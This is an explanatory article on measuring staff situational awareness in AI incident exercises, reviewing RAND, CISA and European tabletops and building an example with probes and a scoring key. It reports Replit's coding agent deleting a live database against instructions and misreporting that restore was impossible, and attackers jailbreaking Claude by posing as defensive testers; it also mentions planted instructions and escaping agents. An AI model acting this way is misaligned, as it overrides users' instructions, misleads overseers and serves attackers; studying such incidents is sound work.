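# Measuring the situational awareness of staff in AI incident response exercises

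## AI incident exercises and the meaning of situational awareness

In an AI incident response exercise, an organisation invents a failure of an AI system, or an attack that uses one, and its staff rehearse their response, usually over a few hours. Observers can easily see whom the staff called, how soon they shut the system down and whether they told a regulator. It is harder to see their situational awareness, which is a person's perception of what is happening, comprehension of what it means and projection of what will happen next. Researchers in aviation began to measure situational awareness in the 1980s, and others in medicine, military command and cyber defence later adopted their methods. Applying these methods to AI incidents is newer and difficult, partly because even the makers of an AI system often cannot tell why it did what it did.

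### AI incidents, misuse and malfunction

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens harm. The OECD's 2024 definitions limit the term to events that have already led to harm and classify events that could lead to harm as "hazards". The broader definition is more useful for response exercises because it is best to respond before harm occurs.

Some incidents are cases of misuse, in which a person uses or manipulates an AI system to cause harm. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that attackers had used its coding tool to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent individually and told the model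 that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and took about ten days to map its extent.

Other incidents are malfunctions, in which an AI system behaves harmfully without anyone intending it to. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. At first, his main source of information about the failure was the agent itself, which reported that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

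Staff rarely know at the start of an incident what kind it is. An altered customer record looks the same whether an intruder or a faulty AI agent changed it, but the two cases require different responses.

### How an exercise runs

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a situation and staff say how they would respond as it unfolds. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the research organisation RAND have used this format for their AI incident exercises. In a simulation exercise, staff search logs, lock accounts and send messages on working or mocked-up systems. Tabletops are far cheaper, but they make it hard to find out what staff would notice unprompted, because the facilitator usually tells everyone the key facts. In a simulation, a key fact may be one line among thousands in a log, so staff can miss it.

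The players are the people who take part as themselves. For an AI incident, they might include the engineers who run the system, the security team, lawyers, communications staff and a senior manager with the authority to switch the system off. A control team runs the exercise. Unlike the players, its members know the scenario truth, which is what the designers have decided is really happening in the scenario. Many exercises also have observers, who take notes and keep out of the discussion.

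The control team moves the story forward through injects, which are pieces of new information given to the players at planned moments, such as an alert, a call from a journalist or an email from a supplier. Designers write the injects in advance and set them out in a timetable, which the exercise programme of the US Department of Homeland Security calls a master scenario events list. It records when each inject goes out, who receives it and what the designers expect the players to do. Some injects are true but irrelevant, because real incidents also produce a lot of irrelevant information.

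During play, the control team delivers the injects on the timetable and plays the parts of outsiders, such as customers, police or the company that supplied the AI model. It answers the players' questions in keeping with the scenario truth. It also has to adapt when players do something unplanned, such as shutting the whole system down in the fifth minute, which can make the next three injects impossible. Judging later what a player should have known at a given moment therefore requires a record of what the control team actually released, and to whom, not just the timetable. After play ends, the players and the control team usually discuss the exercise, and the organisers write a report.

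### How common the exercises are

ISACA, an international association for people who audit, secure and govern information systems, published its yearly survey of cybersecurity staff on 22 September 2026. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 64% of the more than 1,800 respondents worldwide said their organisation had conducted no AI incident exercises. Another 17% said their organisation included AI incidents in broader cyber exercises, and 8% said it conducted AI incident exercises regularly.

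*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) gives a higher figure, 71%, as the share of all organisations, but Hinton shows that this figure is for the 494 European respondents, 5% of whom reported regular exercises. Both percentages are based on individuals' descriptions of their employers, and a security analyst may well not hear of a tabletop exercise that the legal department held.

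Of the AI exercises that took place, 24% covered the exposure of sensitive data through AI systems, 23% covered AI-assisted fraud, phishing or similar deception, and 21% covered misuse of generative AI by employees or other insiders. Only the first could be a malfunction. Hinton's list of topics does not include an AI agent that goes wrong on its own, without a human culprit.

Written preparation is also limited. In the same survey, 48% of respondents said their organisation had no playbook for AI incidents or did not know whether it had one. ISACA's separate 2026 poll on AI surveyed more than 3,400 professionals. Only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one during a security incident (ISACA, 2026). Not knowing this limits situational awareness,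 because a person who does not know how long a shutdown takes cannot foresee how much more damage will occur before it is complete.

### Endsley's definition and its three levels

The phrase "situational awareness" comes from military flying. American fighter crews returning from the wars in Korea and Vietnam are said to have used it for the quality that decided air combat, a grasp of what the opponent was doing and would do a moment later. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, formally defined it in the late 1980s and developed a full theory of it in a 1995 paper, *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. She defined it as "the perception of the elements in the environment" within some stretch of time and space, "comprehension of their meaning", and "projection of their status in the near future".

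The three levels of situational awareness are perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot perceives that the altimeter reading is falling, comprehends that the aircraft has dropped below its safe height for the valley, and projects that at this rate of descent it will reach the ridge in two minutes. A person can fail at any level, and the failures need different remedies. A louder alarm may help a pilot who never looked at the altimeter, but it will do little for one who looked and drew no conclusion.

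The definition is now used well beyond aviation. *SoK* (Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026), a review that narrowed 457 publications on cyber incident response down to 105 studies, adopts it for that field. The review separates a technical side, in which sensors collect and combine data, from a cognitive side, in which a person interprets the data. An exercise that measures staff is concerned only with the cognitive side, which can be poor even when a company has an excellent monitoring dashboard.

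Endsley's theory also covers what helps and hinders awareness. People attend to what matters for their goals and to whatever stands out, and they tend to see what they expect. Working memory is small, so novices lose track quickly, whereas experienced people can match a situation to patterns they already know. Automation often reduces awareness because people are poor at watching for long. It leaves people who used to do a task watching a machine do it, as employees do when they supervise an AI agent.

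Not everyone accepts the model. In 1995, Kip Smith and Peter Hancock proposed that awareness is better understood as an activity, a consciousness directed outwards at a changing task, than as a stock of knowledge. Endsley's 2015 paper *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* reviewed the criticisms and the rival models and concluded that the critics had misunderstood her model. One point of dispute was whether a person must reach the levels in order. Endsley argued that they need not, because someone who understands a situation well can often fill in a reading they never saw. She was defending her own theory, and the debate continues. But most of the tested measures rest on the three levels, which also help exercise designers by replacing one vague question with three that players can answer.

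The same phrase also describes AI models that can tell when someone is testing them, which is a different matter.

### What situational awareness is not

Situational awareness is different from knowing the response plan. It means knowing what is happening in the current incident at a given moment. The plan stays the same before, during and after an incident, so a written quiz can test knowledge of it at any time. A player may know that the plan calls for locking any stolen credential and still fail to notice that someone has used one. Training in the plan helps people see what matters, but only to a degree, and it may help less in AI incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Incident Response* (2026) argues that traditional playbooks break when the system involved acts autonomously.

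Good decisions don't prove awareness either. Someone who switches off a faulty agent because they wrongly believe that hackers control it has made the right decision, but they may change the passwords and switch the agent back on an hour later with the fault still there. A player can also understand everything and choose badly, or lack the authority to choose at all. The psychologist John Flach warned in 1995 that the concept becomes circular if researchers infer lost awareness from a poor response and then explain the poor response by the lost awareness. Researchers can avoid this by measuring awareness and responses separately.

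Workload is the mental effort a task demands, and researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate it on a scale. People miss things when their workload is too high, and also when it is so low that they are bored. A workload rating cannot replace an awareness score, because a busy player may be following events closely and a relaxed one may have lost track of them.

Situational awareness is hardest to separate from sensemaking. Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, who study how people think at work, described sensemaking in 2006 as a continuing effort to understand how people, places and events connect. They treated situational awareness as the state of knowledge a person reaches and sensemaking as the process of reaching it. That process may take a second in a cockpit, but it can take up most of an AI incident exercise, as players form a theory, look for evidence and reject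 the theory. A question asked at minute 40 measures only what players believe at that point, so two players may give the same wrong answer even though one is about to abandon it and the other has stopped looking for evidence.

### The records-agent exercise

The records-agent exercise is an invented example. A company uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent runs on an outside supplier's model and is allowed to edit a customer's record when a ticket (a logged request) names that record. Twelve players from engineering, security, legal and communications respond to the following injects.

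| Minute | What the players learn | What only the control team knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent has changed 40 customer records that no ticket named | An update to the model changed the agent's behaviour |
| 30 | Logs show an unusual login with a service credential | The login was harmless |
| 60 | The supplier says that it updated the model just before the changes began | The update is the cause |

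A service credential is a password or key that a program, rather than a person, uses to log in. Attackers value these credentials because a program's logins attract little attention.

The players weigh four explanations. The first is a planted instruction, in which someone has hidden a command in text the agent reads, such as a customer's email, and the agent has carried it out. The second is a stolen credential, in which an intruder has used the agent's access to change the records. The third is changed model behaviour, in which the agent began to act differently without an attack. The last is "other", for anything the players have not thought of. Either of the first two would make the incident misuse, while changed model behaviour, which is the scenario truth, makes it a malfunction.

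By minute 30, the scenario involves all three levels of awareness. Perception means knowing that 40 records changed without a ticket and that there was an odd login. Comprehension means understanding that the changes fall outside what the agent should do, and that the login might explain them or be a coincidence. Projection depends on which explanation the player favours. A player who blames a stolen credential will expect the changes to stop once the security team locks it, but in this scenario locking it would not address the cause.

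Staff can make some decisions before they know the cause of an incident. Under European Union data protection law, an accidental alteration of personal data can be a breach that the company must report, just as a theft can, and the deadline is generally 72 hours after the company becomes aware of it. The lawyers can therefore start that work at minute 0. The communications staff have a harder task, because telling 40 customers "we were hacked" is very different from telling them "our software made an error".

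The designers included the login at minute 30 to mislead players, as true but irrelevant facts do in real incidents. A careful player should probably think a stolen credential more likely at minute 31 than at minute 29, and would have a good reason to do so despite moving away from the truth. The supplier's news at minute 60 is evidence against a stolen credential, but it shows only that the update came before the changes. The control team knows that the update caused the changes because the designers wrote the scenario that way.

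## What published AI incident exercises record about participants' understanding

Published reports on AI incident exercises mostly describe what participants discussed and recommended, and what information they wished they had. Brief searches of research preprints and of publications by AI safety institutes and financial regulators found no AI incident exercise with a published score for situational awareness. One may still exist, because many organisations keep their exercise reports private and the searches did not cover hospitals.

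A record of what participants wanted to know does not measure what they knew. If officials keep asking who launched an attack, an observer learns that their decisions depend on the answer, but not how many of them already suspected the right culprit or how sure they were. Finding that out requires recording each player's answer at a known moment and comparing it with what was true in the scenario. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had a true answer to compare against, but its organisers report no such individual answers.

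### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND runs a series of "Day After" exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of AI that is often defined as able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. In most of them, players act as senior members of a government facing a sudden AI crisis. Each session lasts two hours, takes ten to 16 players and requires no preparation, so that RAND can repeat the exercise with many groups. According to Rich Girven of RAND, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. The total is now in the hundreds, according to the web page of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

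*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion.

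| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The groups differed a great deal. Most of the third group were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government. Across all four runs, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials.

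In turn 1, an expert briefed the players on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. The briefing did not identify the attacker. Players could ask the expert for clarification before discussing who might be responsible, how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

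Turn 2 was set a week later. A new briefing confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their motives. The players again advised the president, and at the end the facilitator asked them to reconsider their turn 1 recommendations.

In each run, a dedicated notetaker recorded the discussion, listening for the issues players struggled with, the capabilities they wanted and the playbooks they thought the government should have ready. The notes covered both what players explicitly asked for and what their discussion implied they would need. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes and identified the judgements that the players' decisions had depended on. The notes would contain little about players who rarely spoke.

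The first of those judgements was attribution, or working out who was responsible. Players in all four runs debated it because the possible answers required incompatible responses. They thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war and the United States would have to forestall further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. An attack by terrorists might require a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had acted alone, the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks.

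Some players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Players in every run also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive action. They asked which systems the government could shut down without shutting down everything, which infrastructure was most vulnerable, and what harm their own emergency measures would do. Two groups discussed how the public would react. In turn 2, players wanted to know what the AI agents were trying to achieve and how to communicate with them. They also wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate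 attack.

This list is useful for designing an awareness measure because it identifies facts that decisions depended on. The players' questions fall under Endsley's three levels. Knowing which systems the attack has hit is perception, working out who is behind it is comprehension, and judging whether more attacks will follow is projection. But the list does not show how well players could answer these questions. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected uncontrolled AI agents in turn 1, how confident they were, or whether former officials did better than junior analysts.

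### How the same design could measure awareness

RAND withheld the attacker's identity in turn 1 and revealed it in turn 2. To measure comprehension, it would only have needed to record each player's beliefs before the reveal. Near the end of turn 1, the facilitator could have asked every player to write down privately how likely it was that the attacker was China, another state, a terrorist group, an uncontrolled AI agent or someone else. If the control team had collected these before the second briefing, it would have had 50 individual answers over four runs.

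Suppose one player put the chance of a Chinese attack at 70% and the chance of an uncontrolled AI agent at 5%, while another put them at 30% and 40%. The notes might show both arguing for stronger cyberdefences, which would make sense in either case. Their written answers would show that they understood the situation very differently. The answers would also help separate awareness from decision-making. A player who recommended mobilising against China despite thinking it probably innocent would have a different problem from one who recommended it because they were sure China was guilty.

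The design could also cover projection. Players could have predicted in turn 1 whether the attacks would continue and what they would hit next, and those predictions could have been checked against the second briefing, which described the intervening week. Perception would be harder to test, as it is in most tabletop exercises. An expert had just told everyone the main facts, so a question about them would mostly measure whether people had been listening.

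The timing of the questions matters because people remember their earlier beliefs badly once they know the outcome. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed this in 1975. They had asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. A player who says at the end of turn 2 that they suspected an AI agent from the start may therefore be sincere but mistaken. RAND's closing question about turn 1 is useful for reflection but cannot replace a record made at the time.

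The timing of players' written answers would also matter. Answers written before the group discussion would show what each person understood from the briefing alone, while later answers would include what players had learned from one another. Collecting both would take a few minutes and would show whether discussion had moved the group towards the truth or away from it. A printed list of suspects can suggest answers to players, however. An open question, such as "Who do you think did this?", suggests less, but someone then has to sort the answers.

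Even with such a record, a correct answer would not always show good awareness. People who join an exercise in a series about AGI have reason to suspect an AI before they hear any evidence. RAND could reduce this problem by giving some groups a version in which a state was responsible. The evidence in turn 1 may also have been too weak to identify anyone. In that case, a player who suspected several culprits had read the evidence better than one who was 95% sure of an AI agent and happened to be right. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which would make scores from different runs harder to compare.

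The records-agent exercise has no such reveal, because the supplier's message at minute 60 does not confirm the cause. The control team could still compare the players' answers with the scenario truth, but the players would not learn it during play.

### Other scenarios in RAND's series

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) covers ten runs of an exercise with a total of 119 senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped create, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI only amplified existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people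 who might misuse them, and about where to set the thresholds for escalation and deterrence. The capability they wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning.

The wish for early warning concerns perception, since officials cannot respond to an outbreak they have not seen. It does not show how well these 119 people perceived the outbreak in the exercise, and RAND's summary of the findings includes no awareness score. Several of the issues would also be unsuitable for scoring. Scenario designers can mark players on whether they realised a release was accidental, because the designers decide that fact, but they cannot set a correct answer on whether governments ought to restrict AI models, a policy question on which well-informed people disagree.

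*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise with a related difficulty. None of its six runs involved a harmful event. Players first heard that China was planning a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading US company believed it had reached AGI and wanted government support. They needed to judge whether these technical claims were true, but their views on how much time the government had left depended partly on what each of them meant by "AGI". Two players could therefore understand the briefing perfectly and still disagree about whether the company had reached AGI. Organisers would have to define the term before asking players that question.

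The published finding that comes closest to awareness is in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports on three exercises with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large numbers of cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing. In turn 2, a competing open-weight model appeared with equal capabilities and few safeguards. Because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer contain the problem.

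The participants "spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it" because nobody had agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues therefore argue that governments should set such thresholds beforehand. The observation concerns how the groups understood their situation, but the summary of the findings does not report how long the debates lasted or whose reading was right.

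A long debate does not necessarily mean that participants had poor awareness. Two officials might agree on the number of attacks, the damage and the likely next targets, and still disagree about whether these amounted to a national crisis. They would need an agreed definition of a crisis, while an official who had badly underestimated the number of attacks would need better information. Asking each official about the scale of the attacks before asking whether they would call it a crisis would distinguish the two cases.

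The European officials also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks, which might be biased. Jason Lemkin was in a similar position when Replit's agent told him that nobody could restore his data. In an exercise, players may follow events closely and still be wrong because they believe a false statement from the developer. A good record would therefore include what the control team, playing the developer, told them.

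RAND regards the sessions as a source of data on how people reason. Girven counts the "discussions, decisions, and moments of hesitation" as data, and writes that the sessions are beginning to show how decision quality changes as technology speeds up. Hesitation is hard to interpret without knowing what the player believed, because a player may pause out of confusion or because they understand that both options are bad. The Robot Insurgency report contains no measure of decision quality, so readers cannot check how decision quality relates to understanding.

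### Exercises with AI companies and inside them

The US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise on 13 June 2024, at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia. CISA described it as the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on responding to AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts took part over four hours. They came from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from government bodies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, and the participants worked through how their organisations would share information and coordinate. CISA did not disclose the details at the time but later posted the scenario.

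The second exercise, later in 2024, brought in critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. It was meant to test a draft playbook for cooperation between government and companies during AI security incidents. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a CISA web page about both exercises, lists the objectives as exploring opportunities for sharing information, examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, finding weaknesses in response plans, and assessing what government and industry needed in order to work together. These objectives concern organisations and their procedures, not whether individual participants understood the simulated incident.

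The reported benefits fit those objectives. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), Clayton Romans of CISA said the first exercise had helped the agency and the companies learn whom to contact during an AI incident. This is useful knowledge of the response plan, but not awareness of an incident. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks said the exercise had let participants discuss current threats and think about how attackers might use AI in future. Thinking about future threats in general is not projection either.

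AI companies also run their own exercises, but much less about them is public. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. It might begin with a malfunction, in which a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's internal tests, or with misuse, in which someone finds an unexpected way to use an available model.

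Most of this planning concerns the political aftermath. The executives expect the public to turn against AI and politicians to move quickly to restrict it, and they are mainly educating members of Congress before that happens. OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios, none of which they treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi gives no results from any of the exercises. An exercise that starts the day after a disaster also skips the period in which awareness is hardest, when staff have a few odd signals and do not yet know that anything serious has happened.

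### Exercises and proposals that come close to a measure

Some organisers have deliberately given players ambiguous evidence, which makes an exercise better suited to measuring awareness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025, in which participants represented US agencies and foreign governments. They received incomplete intelligence about a possible loss of control over an AI system at a leading laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and hints that China might have developed AGI. Teams had to decide which reports to believe and how strongly to react. The institute concluded that current crisis response methods may be too slow and too dependent on clear information. The report supports this with a general account of the discussion and one participant's remark that no plan exists for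 such events, but it does not compare what the teams believed with what was true in the scenario.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held an exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, on 30 January 2025. Its announcement, *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025), reports that public safety officials discussed how AI tools could delay emergency services, shut them down for long periods or damage public trust in them. The group's director concluded that the threat was growing faster than preparedness. That may well be right, but the announcement reports no measurement of how well the officials recognised the threats in the scenarios.

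Some AI simulations have little to do with staff. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) covers simulations of how AI could affect financial markets, especially through "herding", in which many traders or trading systems make the same move at once. These simulations do not test whether the Bank's staff would notice the problem. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) describes British research that combined 25 expert interviews with a simulated security incident to study how false information spreads through AI tools during a crisis. The research recommends indicators and severity thresholds to help government decide when to escalate. These could later form part of a scoring key, since they would specify what officials should have noticed and how serious they should have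 judged it.

*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) comes closest to measuring awareness, but the tabletop exercise it describes is only a proposal. The exercise is about an AI-assisted campaign to manipulate public opinion. Players receive a series of injects, starting with an ambiguous trigger, followed by messages that vary in wording, artificially emotional content, spread to other platforms, apparent confirmation and pressure to react. At every stage, they identify the signals they have noticed, list alternative explanations, rate the severity and their own confidence, recommend a response and state what evidence would change their minds. The evaluation would include calibration, which is how closely players' confidence matches how often they are right.

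The proposed exercise would compare players who analyse each incident separately, players who begin by asking who was responsible, and players who group related incidents into what the paper calls an information manipulation set. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, players wanted attribution before almost anything else, and this comparison could show whether starting there helps people understand an incident or commits them too early to one explanation. According to the paper, grouping incidents should produce "better structured uncertainty" rather than earlier certainty, but the paper reports no trial. The exercise would provide evidence on perception and comprehension but little on projection, because players do not have to predict what will happen next in the campaign.

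## Writing questions for perception, comprehension and projection

To measure awareness, a control team needs probes (questions it asks a player about the current situation) and a scoring key (the answers it uses to mark the replies). The hard part is choosing what to ask. Designers who write down whatever comes to mind tend to pick facts that are easy to mark, such as the time of an alert, and miss the ones the player's decisions depend on. In *Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review of seventeen techniques, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues therefore treat analysing what a person needs to know as the first step in any assessment of awareness.

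### Goal-directed task analysis

The usual method is goal-directed task analysis. As Endsley explains in *Determining SA requirements*, an analyst lists the goals a person must achieve in a job, then the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires. This information matters more than the person's physical actions. Haffaci (2021) draws this contrast for ship pilots in *Goal directed task analysis*, and it also holds for incident response. One incident lead may read the logs while another phones the supplier, but both need to know whether the agent is still changing records.

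*Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1994) gives a full analysis for controllers who handle aircraft between airports. One of the controllers' goals is to prevent conflicts between aircraft, which requires them to decide, among other things, whether the vertical distance between two aircraft meets the limit. To decide this, they need to know each aircraft's altitude and rate of climb (perception), how the present gap compares with the limit (comprehension), and what the gap will be further along the aircraft's routes (projection).

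Endsley and Rodgers began with an existing list of controllers' tasks. They then interviewed eight experienced controllers separately, for an hour and a half each, after replaying one or two real incidents to jog their memories. From the interviews they drafted a breakdown of each goal, and the controllers corrected it in a second interview of the same length. People who describe their own work tend to generalise, so the researchers also compared the breakdowns with seven taped simulations. Finally, all eight controllers reviewed the complete draft.

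Some of their rules suit AI incidents well. They listed what controllers would ideally know, even if no display showed it, and ignored how controllers would find it out. They also left out static knowledge such as procedures, which keeps a measure of awareness from becoming a test of whether staff remember the response plan.

The method is slow and takes much expert time. *Exploring Cognition and Proficiency in Cybersecurity Incident Response* (Schuster, Fausett and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from aviation that four hours of data collection could cost between $2,400 and $16,400. In cybersecurity, experts are also scarce and their employers secretive, and the paper itself is based on a three-hour interview with one investigator. People who have handled several AI incidents are probably even harder to find.

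Some ways to start writing questions take less work. *A Taxonomy of Cyber Awareness Questions for the User-Centered Design* (Paul and Whitley, 2013) used interviews, observation and card sorting to collect the questions that security analysts asked themselves during a network event. *Development of Situation Awareness Measurement for Cybersecurity Professionals* (Schuster, Fausett and colleagues) proposes building measures from a ransomware simulation, which avoids the need for confidential company information. An organisation could do something similar by walking two or three engineers through a past agent failure and noting what they want to know at each point.

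### The incident lead in the records-agent exercise

In the records-agent exercise, the incident lead is the player who coordinates the response. The lead wants to limit the harm to customers and get the service working properly again. A short analysis might look like this:

| Goal | Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop further harm | Should the agent keep running? | How many records it has changed, and when | Whether the changes fall outside what it may do | How many more records it will change |
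| Find the cause | Which explanation should staff investigate first? | The login, the tickets and the model version | Which explanations fit the evidence | Whether the changes would stop if staff replaced the credential |
| Repair the records | Should staff restore them now or wait? | The time of the last backup | Whether the backup predates the first change | Whether the agent would alter the restored records again |

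The designers then pick a moment, such as minute 35, when the lead has heard about the unusual login but not about the supplier's update, and turn some of these cells into probes. To write projection probes, they must also decide what the agent will do if nobody stops it. Suppose the logs show that it made the 40 changes at a steady pace over two hours, and the designers decide that it will continue at that pace, about ten more records every half hour, while it runs on the updated model.

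| Level | Probe at minute 35 | Answer that earns 1 | An answer that earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | By the last count you received, how many records had the agent changed without a ticket? | 40 | "Hundreds" |
| Perception | What kind of account made the unusual login? | A service credential | "An employee's account" |
| Comprehension | Why do these changes count as a fault? | The agent may edit a record only if a ticket names it, and no ticket named these | "Because there are so many" |
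| Comprehension | Does the evidence so far rule out a planted instruction, a stolen credential or changed model behaviour? | It rules out none of them | "It rules out changed model behaviour, because the login proves a break-in" |
| Projection | If nobody intervenes, how many more records will the agent change without a ticket between minutes 40 and 70? | Any number from 6 to 15 | "None" |
| Projection | If security replaces the credential at minute 40 and the agent carries on with the new one, will it change any more records without a ticket by minute 70? | Yes | "No" |

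A lead who suspects a stolen credential at minute 35 has a decent reason to answer "no" to the last probe. That answer scores zero because the forecast was wrong, even if the reasoning was careful. Asking the question again after minute 60, with its times moved later, would show whether the lead had taken in the supplier's news.

### Hard cases at the boundaries between levels

A player who reports that "the agent was manipulated" may have perceived a customer's email containing a command, and a log entry showing that the agent opened it. The claim that the command caused the changes is an inference, so it belongs under comprehension. Researchers in other fields make the same distinction. *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024), a study of nuclear plant operators, classes reporting a pressure or the state of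 a valve as perception, and judging which accident is occurring and locating the fault as comprehension. Schuster and colleagues likewise suggest treating logged events as the elements of awareness, and their meaning and future states as its higher levels.

The same answer can show different levels of awareness, depending on how much the player had to add to the information they received. If the control team had sent a message saying that security had confirmed the manipulation, a player could just repeat it. Designers should therefore check which injects a player will have seen before classifying a probe.

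Quoting an alert shows that a player has perceived it, but not that they understand it. In *Will You Be Aware?* (Qu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants performed chest compressions on a mannequin while a headset overlaid guidance on their view. Partway through, the mannequin began to bleed or vomit. One participant saw the "blood" but said "Somehow I did not know what happened" and continued the compressions. A player who reports "an unusual login with a service credential" may likewise not understand what happened. To test this, a designer can ask for something the alert does not contain, such as what else the logs should show if an intruder had made that login.

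A participant can also get a perception question wrong and still understand the situation. Qu and colleagues rated awareness as poor whenever a participant got the perception question wrong, whatever the later answers. This rule accounted for 19 of the 24 poor ratings in 60 trials. It suits their experiment, where nobody could understand the bleeding without noticing it. In the records-agent exercise, however, a lead may forget the number 40 and still understand that the agent has done something it should not. Each level therefore needs its own score. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review covering many fields, also advises against combining scores across levels.

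A player can project correctly from a wrong explanation. Suppose the unusual login used the same credential that the agent uses to edit records. A player who blames an intruder predicts that locking the credential will stop the changes, and it will, because the agent can no longer edit anything either. The prediction should be marked correct, but it isn't evidence that the player understands the cause. In the last probe in the table, the agent therefore continues with a new credential after the old one is locked. The changes should then stop if an intruder was making them with the old credential, but continue if the model is faulty.

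Coolen, Draaisma and Loeffen (2019), in *Measuring situation awareness and team effectiveness in pediatric acute care*, met a similar problem in a simulation of a child with a blocked bowel that was losing its blood supply. Of 24 teams, 22 reached the treatment goals in time, regardless of how far their members agreed on the child's condition. The researchers attributed this to dehydration and sepsis fitting the same symptoms and calling for the same fluids. They concluded that scenarios meant to train shared understanding should make different understandings lead to different actions.

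The boundary between comprehension and projection is partly a convention. Endsley and Rodgers list the time until an aircraft should land under comprehension, although it is a forecast. Designers can classify such items either way, but they should decide before the exercise and use the same classification in every exercise so that they can compare the scores for each level.

### Why projection is hard to mark

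Qu and colleagues left out projection questions because they considered them often vague and hard to validate. Instead they asked, "Given your comprehension of the current situation, what do you plan to do?" They compared each answer with what an observer had seen the participant do. Participants ranged from people with no practical experience of resuscitation to certified instructors, so the researchers accepted any plan that made sense, including stopping to wait for professional help.

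This substitution leaves the forecast unmeasured. One participant planned to wipe away the liquid and continue but did not do so, and received a poor rating for awareness, although the failure may have been in carrying out the plan. People can also choose a sensible plan without making a forecast. A lead who expects ten more altered records in the next half hour and one who is following the response plan might both say "switch the agent off", and both would get full marks on a decision question.

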